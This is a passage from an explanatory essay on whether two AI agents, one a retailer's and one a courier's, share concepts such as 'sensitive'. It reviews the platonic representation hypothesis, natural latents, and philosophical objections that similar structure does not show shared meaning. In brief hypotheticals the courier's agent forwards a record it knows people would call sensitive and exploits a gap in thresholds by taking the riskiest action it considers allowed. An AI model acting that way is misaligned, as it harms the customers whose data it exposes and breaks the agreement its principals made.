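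4. The learner computes its estimate as the inner product of two vectors, *f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*). After perfect training, *f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = PMI(*a*, *b*) + *c*. The table of these inner products for all pairs is the model's kernel.
5. Because events, images and texts correspond one to one, two images occur together exactly as often as the two events behind them, and so do the two texts. All three pairs therefore have the same PMI.
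6. It follows that *f*ₓ(*x*₁) · *f*ₓ(*x*₂) − *c*ₓ = *f*ᵧ(*y*₁) · *f*ᵧ(*y*₂) − *c*ᵧ, so the vision model and the language model have the same kernel apart from a constant.

For example, suppose hospitals and ambulances each make up 1% of observations. If they were unrelated, 0.01% of nearby pairs would be a hospital and an ambulance. If the actual share is 0.2%, they occur together 20 times as often as they would by chance, and their PMI is log 20, or about 3. A model trained only on pictures and a model trained only on text would both arrive at this number.

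The constants also cancel out of the distances between vectors, so the two models' clouds of points would have exactly the same shape. CKA would be 1, as would RSA with straight-line distance.

The argument depends mostly on the one-to-one assumption. *Back into Plato's Cave* points out that real images and texts correspond many to many, since "a dog on a beach" fits thousands of photographs and each photograph has many possible captions. The assumption also requires each event to appear as often in images as in texts. If people photograph ambulances parked outside hospitals but write about them mainly after accidents, the image and text models will learn different rates at which ambulances appear with hospitals.

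Step 4 has a limit too, because not every table of PMI values can be written as inner products. Huh and colleagues prove that this is possible if different events never occur together more often than by chance, and if some further conditions hold. The hospital and the ambulance do not meet the first condition, so the proof does not cover them. Huh and colleagues call that condition strict and expect that it can be relaxed. In addition, the language models behind most agents learn by predicting text, without comparing pairs, though Huh and colleagues cite evidence that such models pick up similar relations. Finally, the kernel records only how often two events occur near each other, so it does not distinguish a cause from its effect.

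### Colour as an illustration

Colours are a convenient test because scientists have measured how similar they look to people. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared the distances between 18 English colour words in language models with the distances between the colours in human perception. On a rank correlation where 1 is a perfect match, the best layer of BERT reached 0.26. Larger models generally did better, and the smallest version of BERT reached only 0.08. Simple counts of which words appear near each other, with no neural network, reached 0.17, so these counts capture some of the structure of colour.

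Huh and colleagues added a comparison with images. They counted how often pairs of colours appeared within four pixels of each other in small photographs, calculated the PMI of each pair, and arranged the colours in three dimensions so that those with high PMI were close together. They also arranged 20 colour words by the distances between them in two language models. After rotation and scaling, all the arrangements looked roughly like the human one. They show this resemblance in pictures but give no similarity score. The correlations that Abdou and colleagues found were modest. Colour is also a favourable case, because it varies smoothly and people describe it with a small set of common words.

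### Limits that the authors accept

Huh and colleagues say that two models can't converge if they have access to fundamentally different information. For example, no description fully conveys a total solar eclipse, and some abstract statements are hard to show in a picture. For such cases, they suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the information shared by the models' inputs and the capacity of each model limit how far the two converge.

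The researchers tested this with images that have very long captions. They used a language model to shorten each caption to several lengths, then measured how well the shortened captions matched the images. Longer captions gave higher overlap, as the weaker version predicts. The researchers call the test preliminary. A longer caption also gives a language model more text to process, which might raise the overlap by itself.

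Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher who has advised three of the four authors, thinks the hypothesis is wrong. He told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia images and captions contain very similar information by design, but that most data has features that don't translate into another medium. He noted that people visit art museums even though they could read the catalogue. The caption test partly supports him, since the match weakened as the captions left more out.

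The hypothesis also applies only to systems that do many things well. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and either may rely on shortcuts that don't reflect reality. This limit matters if the developer of the courier's agent trained it mainly to plan routes. Huh and colleagues also say that robotics has not yet shown the same convergence, and that models may be similar partly because researchers share habits and hardware.

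### Later support

In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) asks whether two systems that predict nearly the same observations must have similar internal structure. He represents each system as a machine with hidden states that gives the probability of each observation after each action. If the machines can take any form, their structures can differ, even for some simple environments. But if each is the smallest possible machine of certain kinds, they must be nearly the same, with a difference proportional to the difference in their predictions. So good prediction is not enough for convergence in this setting, and something must also push models towards compact solutions. The result does not establish whether large networks contain such machines.

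If images and text reflect the same reality, data of one kind should help a model learn about the other. *Better Together* (2025) reports that unpaired data from another modality improved image and audio classifiers, but leaves open whether images or audio would help with text. Convergence also appears in chemistry. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes seven separately trained models of how atoms interact. When researchers mapped them into one space, all seven showed the same periodic organisation of the elements, though physics has an unusually definite structure for such models to find.

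If brains also represent the world's structure, more capable language models should resemble them more closely. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and judged that they broadly support this. However, when one of the studies compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Most of the 25 studies fitted a linear map from the model to brain activity, and a wider model gives such a map more inputs.

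Models that predict the effects of actions would be the most relevant case for agents, but according to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly studied whether these models converge.

### What convergence would mean for the retailer and the courier

If the hypothesis were fully true, translating between the two agents' models would be easy. Huh and colleagues expect that a simple function would be enough and that researchers might find it without matched examples. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) supports this for text. It describes a method that learned to translate one model's representations into another's without matched texts. The translations kept enough information to infer attributes of the original documents.

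The hypothesis directly concerns similar arrangement, one of the four senses of sharing a concept. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) distinguishes similar arrangement from matching individual items across modalities. The similarities among one model's image vectors may be identical to those among another model's caption vectors, yet an image's vector may not be closest to its own caption's vector until someone rotates one model's vectors to align them with the other's.

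In the ideal case, where the two clouds differ only by a rotation and a shift, the variables would also be translatable. The clouds would contain the same information, so if a weighted sum of the retailer's numbers gave a sensitivity grade, some weighted sum of the courier's numbers would give the same grade. Real models are only partly similar, so this is not guaranteed for them.

Even if the models converged completely, the agents could still reach different verdicts, because they could start withholding records at different grades of sensitivity. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that what people say is also part of reality, so two sufficiently good models would both predict how people use the word "sensitive". That would help a great deal, since the retailer and the courier could agree to follow ordinary usage and both agents could predict what it covers. But the courier's agent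 could correctly predict that people would call the hospital note sensitive and still forward it, because its developer had trained it to put fast delivery first.

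## The view that the environment fixes which concepts are learned

John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, argues that very different minds will end up tracking certain variables, such as the temperature of a gas, because of how the world is structured. He calls these variables natural abstractions. His claim is about individual concepts rather than whole arrangements of inputs. If two agents both track such a variable, and a term in their agreement refers to it, the term has a counterpart in each agent's model. That would be more useful to the retailer and the courier than a high similarity score.

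### Three claims in one hypothesis

The LessWrong forum's page *Natural Abstraction* reproduces Wentworth's original wording, which contains three claims. The first is that, for most systems, the information that matters far from the system can be described with many fewer numbers than the system itself. The second is that these compact summaries are the concepts people typically use, and the third is that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones.

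The first claim, about the world, has the most support. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview, Wentworth points out that six numbers give the position and orientation of a water bottle, though it contains about 6 × 10²³ particles. He attributes this to locality and noise. Things directly affect only what is next to them, so information has to pass through many steps to travel far, and noise destroys most of it on the way. His "telephone theorem" makes this precise for an infinite chain of steps, where only information that the chain passes on perfectly survives. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, worked out a full proof. They stress that the theorem doesn't show that the surviving information is compact, and that its compactness remains an observation about our universe.

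The claim about learners is harder to support. No mind can store everything, and Wentworth expects minds that need to predict similar things to keep similar information. But they could keep it in different forms. A gear has a rotation speed and a temperature, and Chan and colleagues note that a mind could instead track some weighted sum of the two. If any weights worked, there would be a continuous range of slightly different concepts. The hypothesis also requires useful abstractions to be fairly few and distinct, and Chan and colleagues found no theorem showing that they are.

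Wentworth's main evidence about human concepts is how children learn words. A one-megabyte image has 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images, and a learner who considered every way of sorting them into apples and non-apples would need about that many labelled examples. A child needs only one or two, so children must already have a short list of things that a word might mean. This is good evidence that people share such a list, but it is weaker evidence about AI models, because people also share a brain design.

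### When one agent's variable determines another's

To find out when one agent's latent variable is sure to be a function of another's, Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob. Both observe a system with two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and both give the same probability to every combination of observations:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Alice's model) = *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Bob's model).

They may still explain the observations with different latent variables, Λᴬ and Λᴮ. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice thinks a list of numbers comes from rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. Alice wants to know whether Bob's network must contain the die's bias in some form.

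The answer depends on two conditions.

*Mediation.* Once you know the latent variable, neither part tells you anything more about the other:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) · *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).

The first 100 rolls of the die help you predict the next 100 only by revealing the die's bias, so the bias mediates between the two sets of rolls.

*Redundancy.* You can work out the latent variable from either part alone:

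Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

The bias approximately meets this condition too, since either set of 100 rolls gives a reasonable estimate of it.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. It contains all the information that the two parts share, and nothing else.

The main step in the theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. If Bob's variable is a mediator and Alice's is redundant, then Bob's variable determines Alice's.

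1. Fix a value of Bob's variable. By mediation, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are now independent.
2. So *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too, since each depends on only one part.
3. By redundancy, both of them equal Alice's variable, so they always equal each other.
4. If Alice's variable could still take two values, *a* and *b*, then by independence *f*₁(*X*₁) would sometimes be *a* while *f*₂(*X*₂) was *b*. Step 3 rules this out, so only one value is possible.

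Anyone who knows Bob's variable can therefore work out Alice's.

The full theorem assumes that both agents' variables are mediators, meaning that each fully explains how the two parts are related. Alice can then be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is also redundant. The four steps prove the "if". For the "only if", Bob could use *X*₁ as his variable, since it counts as a mediator: once you know *X*₁, you can learn nothing more about it from *X*₂. Alice's variable must then be a function of *X*₁. Bob could also use *X*₂, so her variable must be a function of *X*₂ as well, which makes it redundant.

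The guarantee is one-way because Bob's network must encode the bias but may also encode much that Alice can't recover. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, each agent's variable can be worked out from the other's.

Real variables meet the conditions only approximately. Let *H*(*A* | *B*) be the uncertainty about *A*, in bits, that remains on average after learning *B*. (The result of a fair coin flip has an uncertainty of 1 bit.) Suppose that the two parts still share εₘ bits of information once Bob's variable is known, and that each part leaves at most εᵣ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Then

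*H*(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ εₘ + 2εᵣ,

so small failures of the conditions make the translation only slightly uncertain.

### A gas, a coin and a case with no natural latent

Temperature is the standard example of a natural latent. Suppose a sealed container holds helium at 20 °C and normal pressure, and let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two cubic millimetres of gas on opposite sides. Each contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ atoms. The energy of one atom gives the temperature only to within about 80%, but averaging over *N* atoms reduces the error by a factor of √*N*, here about 160 million. Either cubic millimetre is therefore enough to estimate the temperature to within about two millionths of a degree, so redundancy holds almost perfectly. Mediation also holds, because collisions have scrambled everything else. Once you know the temperature, you can learn practically nothing about the speeds of the atoms on one side from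 the speeds of those on the other.

Wentworth and Lorell work through the error bound with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two batches of 1,000 flips. The bias mediates between them exactly, so εₘ = 0. The redundant variable is whether the first batch has more heads or tails. The first batch determines this exactly, and the second usually has the same majority unless the coin is nearly fair.

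A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within roughly 0.03 in either direction. The second batch is therefore little help when the bias is between 0.47 and 0.53, which happens 6% of the time. Each such case leaves about 1 bit of uncertainty, for an average of about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives εᵣ = 0.058. According to the theorem, someone who knows the bias is left with at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, compared with 1 bit at the start. (The actual figure is about 0.04.)

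The majority is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the batches. If one batch has 900 heads, the other probably has about 900 too, and knowing that both have a majority of heads doesn't explain why the counts are so close. The coin's bias is a better candidate, although no batch determines all its decimal places. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from either batch but leaves some of the relation between the batches unexplained.

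If each batch has only one flip, there is no natural latent. The two flips are still related, since after one head the chance of another is 2/3. But all four combinations of heads and tails can occur, so any variable that you can work out from either flip alone must be a constant, and a constant can't explain why the flips tend to match. Alice may explain the match by the coin's bias. Bob may suppose that the second flip copies the first a third of the time and is otherwise fair. They make identical predictions about the two flips, but nothing in Bob's model corresponds to the coin's bias in Alice's model.

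Many everyday concepts also fail the simple test. You can't tell a dog from a cat from one atom, and you can't learn from a single three-legged dog that dogs usually have four legs. Wentworth and Lorell avoid the second problem by treating large groups of dogs as the parts. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* suggests that everyday concepts are more complicated structures built from several natural latents, and describes these structures as work in progress.

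### Whether real agents meet the conditions

The theorem requires two agents to agree exactly on the probabilities of *X*₁ and *X*₂, though they can disagree about other things. Its error bound does not cover small differences in these probabilities. Wentworth and Lorell examined this weakness in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). Suppose Alice assigns a one-in-a-million chance to both parts containing the same random file of a billion bits, and otherwise expects both to be blank. Bob expects them always to be blank. Their probabilities differ by at most one in a million, but in Alice's model the parts share about 1,000 bits on average, and no variable in Bob's model can be used to recover any of them.

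*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) offers a partial remedy, a theorem about variables that stay natural when the proportions of a mixture change. Wentworth also says that a version of the theory based on the shortest programs that fit the data tolerates small disagreements. Still, models from different companies can differ by much more than one in a million, and a difference over unusual records could easily go unnoticed.

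The agents must also divide the world into parts in the same way. Chan and colleagues object that this division can determine whether any information is redundant. Imagine two particles on a line. Their midpoint is at −5 or 5, and independently of that, either particle may be 2 units ahead of the other. Physicists describe such systems both by the two positions and by the midpoint and the difference between the positions. If the parts are the two positions, you can tell from either one which side of zero both particles are on. If the parts are the midpoint and the difference, knowing one gives you no information about the other.

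Wentworth replies that physics provides a preferred division, because things interact with their neighbours, so it makes little sense to combine distant patches of space into one variable. Jenner doubts that this excludes descriptions such as the midpoint. Wentworth's reply is convincing for a gas but less helpful for a customer record. An agent could divide the record by field, by order or by customer, and there is no physical distance on which to base the choice.

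A third problem is that "a function of Bob's variable" may be one that nobody can compute. Chan and colleagues give the example of a one-way function, a scrambling method from cryptography that loses no information but is infeasible to reverse. A network that predicts *X*₂ from *X*₁ has to pass everything it uses through each layer, so the complete output of a layer is a mediator and must encode any natural latent. The theorem doesn't show where in the layer the latent is or how to read it. This may be less of a problem in practice, since researchers have learned to translate text embeddings between models. Wentworth thinks that anyone who tries to apply the theory directly to language models is probably confused about it.

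### "Temperature", "sensitive" and "fair"

An agreement to keep a delivery of vaccines below 8 °C would be a good case for the theory. Thermometers at both ends of a well-mixed cold box show nearly the same temperature, and both agents can define the term by those readings.

Whether "sensitive" is redundant depends on what the parts are. It isn't redundant if they are the fields of one customer record, because the delivery note reveals that the customer is in hospital, but the postcode and jacket size don't.

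People's opinions are a more promising choice. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the verdicts of two groups of 1,000 people on whether a record is sensitive. The share of people who would say yes takes the place of the bias in the coin example. If that share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the two groups' majorities agree on about 98% of records. Opinion is almost evenly split on nearly all the rest. So redundancy can hold very well on average but fail for the records most likely to cause a dispute. It fails much more often with individuals in place of groups, as the low agreement among human raters in the study by Meisenbacher and colleagues suggests.

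This fits Wentworth's account of social concepts such as laws. People make laws, but many courts and police officers apply them in the same way, so an observer can learn the laws by watching any large sample of those courts and officers. The observer can't change the laws by thinking about them differently. If the retailer and the courier adopted a legal definition of "sensitive", they would gain some of this redundancy.

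"Fair" is the least promising of the three terms. Suppose the agents agree to share the cost of failed deliveries fairly. Some people would split it equally, some would charge whoever was at fault, and some would charge whoever could best afford it. Each standard could be redundant among the people who hold it, since it could be learned from a large sample of them. But a sample of people who favour equal splits doesn't show what the others mean by "fair". Both agents could understand all three standards and still not know which one the agreement refers to.

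### How many natural abstractions there are

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, reviewed Wentworth's earlier mathematics in 2023. He shared the aim and thought the intuitions were good, but found that Wentworth had oversold the results. One theorem worked only for infinitely many variables, so Soares asked how it could explain the concept of a window, when there are only finitely many windows. Chan and colleagues raised a similar objection about distance. The rotation speed of a gear matters to someone nearby, but noise hides it from someone in another galaxy, so a theorem about infinite distance doesn't identify it as an abstraction.

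Wentworth accepted much of this and said the finite case had turned out harder than he expected. The 2025 theorem largely resolves the objection about infinity, since it requires only two parts and gives an explicit error bound.

Soares also suspects that a definition loose enough to include windows will include a huge number of other things, and that a mind's design, training and goals determine which of them it notices. Wentworth replies that minds do choose differently, but from a fairly small set that the environment provides. The theorem is compatible with either view. If Alice's variable is natural, every complete explanation of how *X*₁ and *X*₂ are related must encode it, but an agent that never needs to relate those two parts may have no such explanation.

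Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect learners to pick out natural latents, which they present as an intuition rather than a theorem. A system with limited memory should favour the smallest summary that still allows prediction, and a system that has to cope with missing inputs should favour information it can recover from several places.

### Whether human values are natural abstractions

Wentworth told AXRP that people care about things like trees and windows and very little about fluctuations in quantum fields. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* puts this more formally, treating human values as functions of latent variables in people's models of the world. If those variables are natural, an AI model will have counterparts of them, which greatly narrows what it still has to learn about human values.

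But a function of natural variables isn't necessarily natural. The temperature of a room is a natural latent, whereas "too hot" depends on whether the room is a sauna or a nursery. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, has long made the similar argument that people draw the boundaries of some categories, which he calls unnatural categories, according to what they value. A mind with different values may have no reason to draw the same boundaries, however well it predicts the world.

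In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces his disagreement with Yudkowsky to the natural abstraction hypothesis. He thinks Yudkowsky basically rejects it and expects AI systems to have alien concepts, at least where it matters. Yudkowsky replied that he expects some overlap in concepts that serve only to predict nature, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts about actions and what things can be used for, and the least in concepts that involve a mind's own workings. For example, an AI might have no concept of "easy to understand", because easiness is not in the environment and the AI may have nothing like effort.

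"Sensitive" combines both kinds of concept. An agent has to predict how likely a leak of each record is to hurt the customer, then use its values to decide how high that likelihood must be before it withholds the record.

One reply, as with the platonic representation hypothesis, is that a good model can also learn what people value, as a fact about people. Current language models use phrases like "easy to understand" much as people do, which is some evidence against the idea that such concepts will be missing. But learning what people value is not enough. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* distinguishes a system that only tracks "quoted human concepts" from one that builds those concepts into its own goals. It may also be hard to tell whether a model has learned "good" or "seems good to people", because both could be natural abstractions and they coincide in most examples.

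### Tests so far

Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim. He originally planned to simulate physical systems, check that compact summaries predict what happens far away, compare the summaries with human concepts, and see whether trained models use them. Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that almost two years had passed without a major test. Wentworth answered that he had run only fairly simple checks on small networks that read handwritten digits, and was still working out what to measure. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has only the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers, though it also lists newer theoretical work such as Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation*.

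The evidence from other research is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite many findings of similar features in separately trained image networks. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, who trained small networks on tasks from group theory, a branch of algebra. The networks learned different representations, in different orders, even when they had the same design and saw the data in the same order. The tasks have exact mathematical answers, so vagueness in the tasks can't explain the difference.

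The similarity scores that Wentworth and Lorell cite as evidence don't measure whether any particular variable is redundant. A more direct test would train different networks on sequences of rolls from biased dice, where the bias is approximately a natural latent, and on pairs of coin flips, where no variable is. The theorem implies that every network that predicts the dice well encodes their bias, but it has no such implication for the coins.

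## The view that matching structure does not show shared meaning

Philosophers disagreed about whether two neural networks with the same structure share meanings long before anyone compared language models. Paul Churchland proposed in 1989 that a concept is a region in the space of a network's possible activations. Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019) illustrate the idea in *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience* with a space divided in two by an irregular surface, where the most typical example of each concept is at the centre of its region. On this view, two thoughts have similar meanings if they lie close together.

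Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in their 1992 book *Holism* that this works only within a single network. Two people's concepts can be close together only if they lie in the same space, and two spaces are the same only if their dimensions stand for the same properties. To compare the retailer's "sensitive" with the courier's, someone would first have to show that the two models' dimensions mean the same thing, which raises the original question again.

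### Networks that learned colours

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that researchers should compare the distances between activation patterns instead of comparing dimensions. Their measure is like RSA but doesn't rank the distances. It works on networks with different numbers of neurons, and researchers don't need to know what any neuron stands for.

Laakso and Cottrell tested this by training small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the samples in four formats, which the researchers compare to the senses of different species. Three formats represented measurements of each sample at 12 wavelengths of light, as plain decimals, as binary digits, or in a code that spread each measurement over five neighbouring units. The fourth was the sample's serial number, which still contained some information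 because the samples were listed in order of colour.

Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks per format from different random weights, each with three neurons in its middle layer. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks with the same format, above 0.8 between networks with different wavelength formats, and somewhat lower between the wavelength networks and the serial-number networks. In a second experiment, they varied the size of the middle layer from one to ten neurons. Networks with one or two neurons failed to learn the task, but those with three to ten had an average correlation of 0.93 with others of the same format. They published a longer account in 2000.

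Some of this similarity was already in the inputs. The decimals and the spread-out code had a correlation of nearly 1 as inputs, so the networks could be expected to arrange them alike. The serial numbers are a better test because they were almost uncorrelated with the other inputs. In the second experiment, the correlation between networks trained on serial numbers and networks trained on wavelengths was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think this was probably because they had trained these networks for less time.

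Laakso and Cottrell trained all their networks to give the same five labels and found that the arrangements were similar. The retailer and the courier would have to reason in the opposite direction, from similar arrangements to the conclusion that their agents give the same labels.

### Similar meanings, different cases

Churchland called the colour experiment a decisive answer to the objection. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that the experiment addressed a different question. The dimensions in Churchland's example of a space of faces stand for properties that make faces look alike, such as nose width, but the dimensions in the colour networks are neurons. A match between patterns of neural activity would establish a match in meaning only if the same pattern always had the same meaning, and Fodor and Lepore found no argument for that.

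They add that the effect of a pattern depends on the rest of the brain. A pattern of activity in a group of neurons might make an animal flee, but if the same neurons, with the same connections to one another, were part of a larger brain, that pattern might do something else or nothing at all. For AI agents, this means two models could share a state that marks the hospital note as private, even though the state stops disclosure in only one of them.

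Another of their examples is less convincing. One person sorts things only by hardness, colour and weight. Another also sorts them by how alive they are, and believes that rocks are quite lively. The two people's concepts of a rock match on the three shared dimensions but are obviously different. This is a good objection to fitting a smaller space inside a larger one, which is what Fodor and Lepore took Churchland to propose. But Laakso and Cottrell compared all the distances between the things tested, and a belief in lively rocks would change the distance from rocks to turtles. Their score would not reflect the difference only if liveliness had little effect on those distances.

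The part of the reply that matters most for agreements is that two terms with merely similar meanings, unlike two with the same meaning, often apply to different cases. Fodor and Lepore point out that being in a coma on your deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but it isn't being dead. A life insurer pays out only after a death. Small differences can also matter a great deal to what someone should do. For example, a landscape with a tiger in it may look much like the same landscape without one.

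Fodor and Lepore conclude that similarity of meaning is probably of no use to a theory of meaning. Similar concepts could still be good enough for two agents if the cases where the concepts differ were rare or had minor consequences, but the agents can't determine this from a similarity score.

### Which property a state represents

Landau and Keren apply Fodor's older disjunction problem to the platonic representation hypothesis. Suppose a state inside a network becomes active when the network is shown a dog, and sometimes when it is shown a horse in poor light. The state might mean "dog" and sometimes be mistaken, or it might mean "dog, or horse in poor light" and never be mistaken. A record of when the state is active fits both interpretations. Finding a second network with the same pattern doesn't help, because the same question arises for that network.

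This is a smaller problem for the retailer and the courier than different verdicts would be. If both agents withhold a note about an operation on the customer's dog, they have no dispute with each other, whether or not "sensitive" properly covers pets. The question starts to matter in practice when someone else, such as a customer or a court, asks whether the agents kept to their rule.

Many philosophers have tried to solve the disjunction problem by appealing to function. They argue that a state represents whatever its function is to indicate, and misrepresents when it fails to perform that function. In the classical versions of this theory, functions come from evolution, which would exclude language models. Landau and Keren prefer the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which functions can also come from learning and design. They conclude that researchers should study what a state does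 in a particular task and which later parts of the network use it.

Two similar states can therefore differ in meaning. One developer may have trained its agent to withhold whatever makes customers complain, and the other to withhold whatever the law protects. As long as the two categories coincide, the agents' states will be active in the same cases. A change in the law could make them active in different cases.

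Landau and Keren also present the work of Gröger and colleagues on chance similarity as a practical case of the disjunction problem. The connection is loose, because calibration can remove chance similarity, but the disjunction problem applies equally to real similarity.

*Reality and Practice* accepts that models are converging but disputes what they converge on. It points out that the mathematics used by Huh and colleagues is purely relational: their measures compare relations among inputs, and in their idealised world the models converge on a statistic about which things occur together. None of this requires a reality behind the data. The paper's alternative draws on the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which categories are useful groupings whose members resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family. On this view, pictures and words match because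 people use them together in a shared physical world, and models learn the structure of that changing practice at one point in time.

Under this reading, two agents can still rely on the ordinary use of "sensitive". But if usage changes, agents trained at different times may have learned different uses of the word. Family resemblance also doesn't determine where a category ends, so two agents could learn the same resemblances and still set different boundaries.

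### The same scale with different thresholds

How much two such agents disagree is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that two agents agree not to take harmful actions. Both models give every action a harm score *h* between 0 and 1, and the scores are always identical, as is everything else in the layers that a researcher would compare. The scores of possible actions are spread evenly over the range. The retailer's agent calls an action harmful if *h* is above 0.6, and the courier's agent if *h* is above 0.7. They disagree about every action in between:

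*P*(disagreement) = *P*(0.6 < *h* ≤ 0.7) = 0.1.

CKA, RSA, CCA and neighbour overlap all give a perfect score of 1, and the Procrustes distance is 0. Stitching also reveals no problem, because the courier's later layers receive exactly the same numbers as usual.

The 10% figure assumes that the agents face a random selection of actions. If most of their decisions concern actions with scores between 0.5 and 0.8, they disagree on a third of those actions. The courier's agent may also have a reason to choose disputed actions. Suppose riskier actions save money, so it always takes the riskiest action it considers allowed. If it has 20 random actions to choose from, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one scores between 0.6 and 0.7, in which case it takes an action that the retailer's agent considers forbidden.

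Differences can also add up along a chain. If the courier hires a subcontractor whose agent has a threshold of 0.8, each company disagrees with its direct partner on 10% of actions, but the retailer and the subcontractor disagree on 20%. Fodor and Lepore make the same point about the meanings of words and sentences. The meaning of "cat" partly resembles that of "the leopard is on the mat", because cats and leopards are both felines. The leopard sentence partly resembles "the explosion caused a lot of damage", because leopards and explosions are both dangerous, but "cat" has nothing in common with the explosion sentence.

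A defender of convergence could say that the retailer's and courier's agents share the concept of harm but tolerate different amounts of it. This is partly right, because they would never disagree about which of two actions is more harmful, so they could safely promise to choose the less harmful one. But a promise not to take harmful actions depends on the threshold, which may be a single number in the last layer. Comparing the agents' verdicts on 50 random actions would reveal at least one disagreement 99.5% of the time.

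Braun, Grant and Saxe proved that a network's outputs can change while its middle layer stays the same. Their proof covers this case and many others. It shows that representation and function can be completely independent, but not how independent they are in trained language models.

### Language models on 800 problems

Usama and Chang argue that this separation is normal in language models. They compared pairs of models that gave the same or different answers, and they also report three results in which similarity did not go together with successful reasoning. Their 800 problems were divided equally among mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions.

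The first result is that the models' representations were more similar on hard problems than on easy ones. The average CKA between models was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 problems that at least 10 solved. Neighbour overlap showed the same pattern, at 0.645 on the hard problems and 0.584 on the easy ones. The CKA pattern also held when Usama and Chang included two models with 70 and 72 billion weights. If models became similar by representing reality correctly, you would expect them to be more similar on the problems that most of them solved.

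Usama and Chang suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model draws on at each step. The six models tested spread their attention more evenly over the text on harder problems. They would then take in roughly the same mixture of words, which could make their representations alike without any shared understanding, though the evidence for this explanation is only a correlation.

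The pattern also does not hold in every subject. CKA was higher on hard problems than on easy ones by 0.110 in science and 0.084 for misconceptions, but by only 0.007 for common sense. In mathematics it was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. They thought of this explanation after seeing the results and say it needs separate testing. If they are right, similarity may be a reasonable sign of agreement when two agents calculate a refund, but not when they judge what is sensitive.

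Their second result compares layers before and after each model's "decision", the first layer at which a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and it fell by more than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs of models. This would suggest that models take in a problem similarly and then work out their answers differently.

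But the size of the drop seems to depend on how the layers are grouped. When Usama and Chang grouped them by depth, the deep layers had a CKA of 0.917, only slightly below the 0.944 of the middle layers. Late layers also prepare the next piece of text, and each family of models divides text into pieces differently. Some of the difference between late layers may therefore be unrelated to reasoning.

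The third result is about information that models share but apparently don't use. Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict from one model's representations whether that model would answer correctly. The probe was right 66% of the time when they applied it to another model. When they removed the directions that the probe relied on, only 1.5% of the models' answers changed.

That test used only five problems, because no others were solved by all 14 models. On the 224 easier problems, 5.5% of answers changed. The shared information was also weak. It predicted correctness only about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome, which would have been right 62.9% of the time, so it is unsurprising that removing it had little effect. The method also assumes that information about correctness lies along straight directions, and would miss it in any other form.

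The three results are good evidence that a high CKA doesn't mean that models reason alike, especially as untrained networks scored even higher. They are weaker evidence that models lack shared concepts, because none of the tests measured whether two models apply a term to the same cases. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues give a similar warning about RSA, which developed from Laakso and Cottrell's method. They show that researchers who use it to compare complex systems, such as primate brains and image networks, can draw wrong conclusions about how those systems work.

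### Concepts that transfer between models

The best evidence against this view comes from experiments that move a single concept from one model to another. If a concept from the retailer's model also changes what the courier's model does, the two models share more than a similar structure.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, did this with three chat models of seven or eight billion weights each. Their method has three steps:

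1. Run pairs of contrasting texts, such as "Pretend you're happy" and "Pretend you're sad", through the first model. Find the direction in which its representations differ, for example by averaging the differences. This is the steering vector for "happiness", *v*.
2. Run the same texts through both models, and find the matrix *T* that best converts the first model's representations into the second's, by minimising ‖*Y* − *XT*‖.
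3. Multiply the steering vector by *T* and add the result, *vT*, to the second model's representations while it writes.

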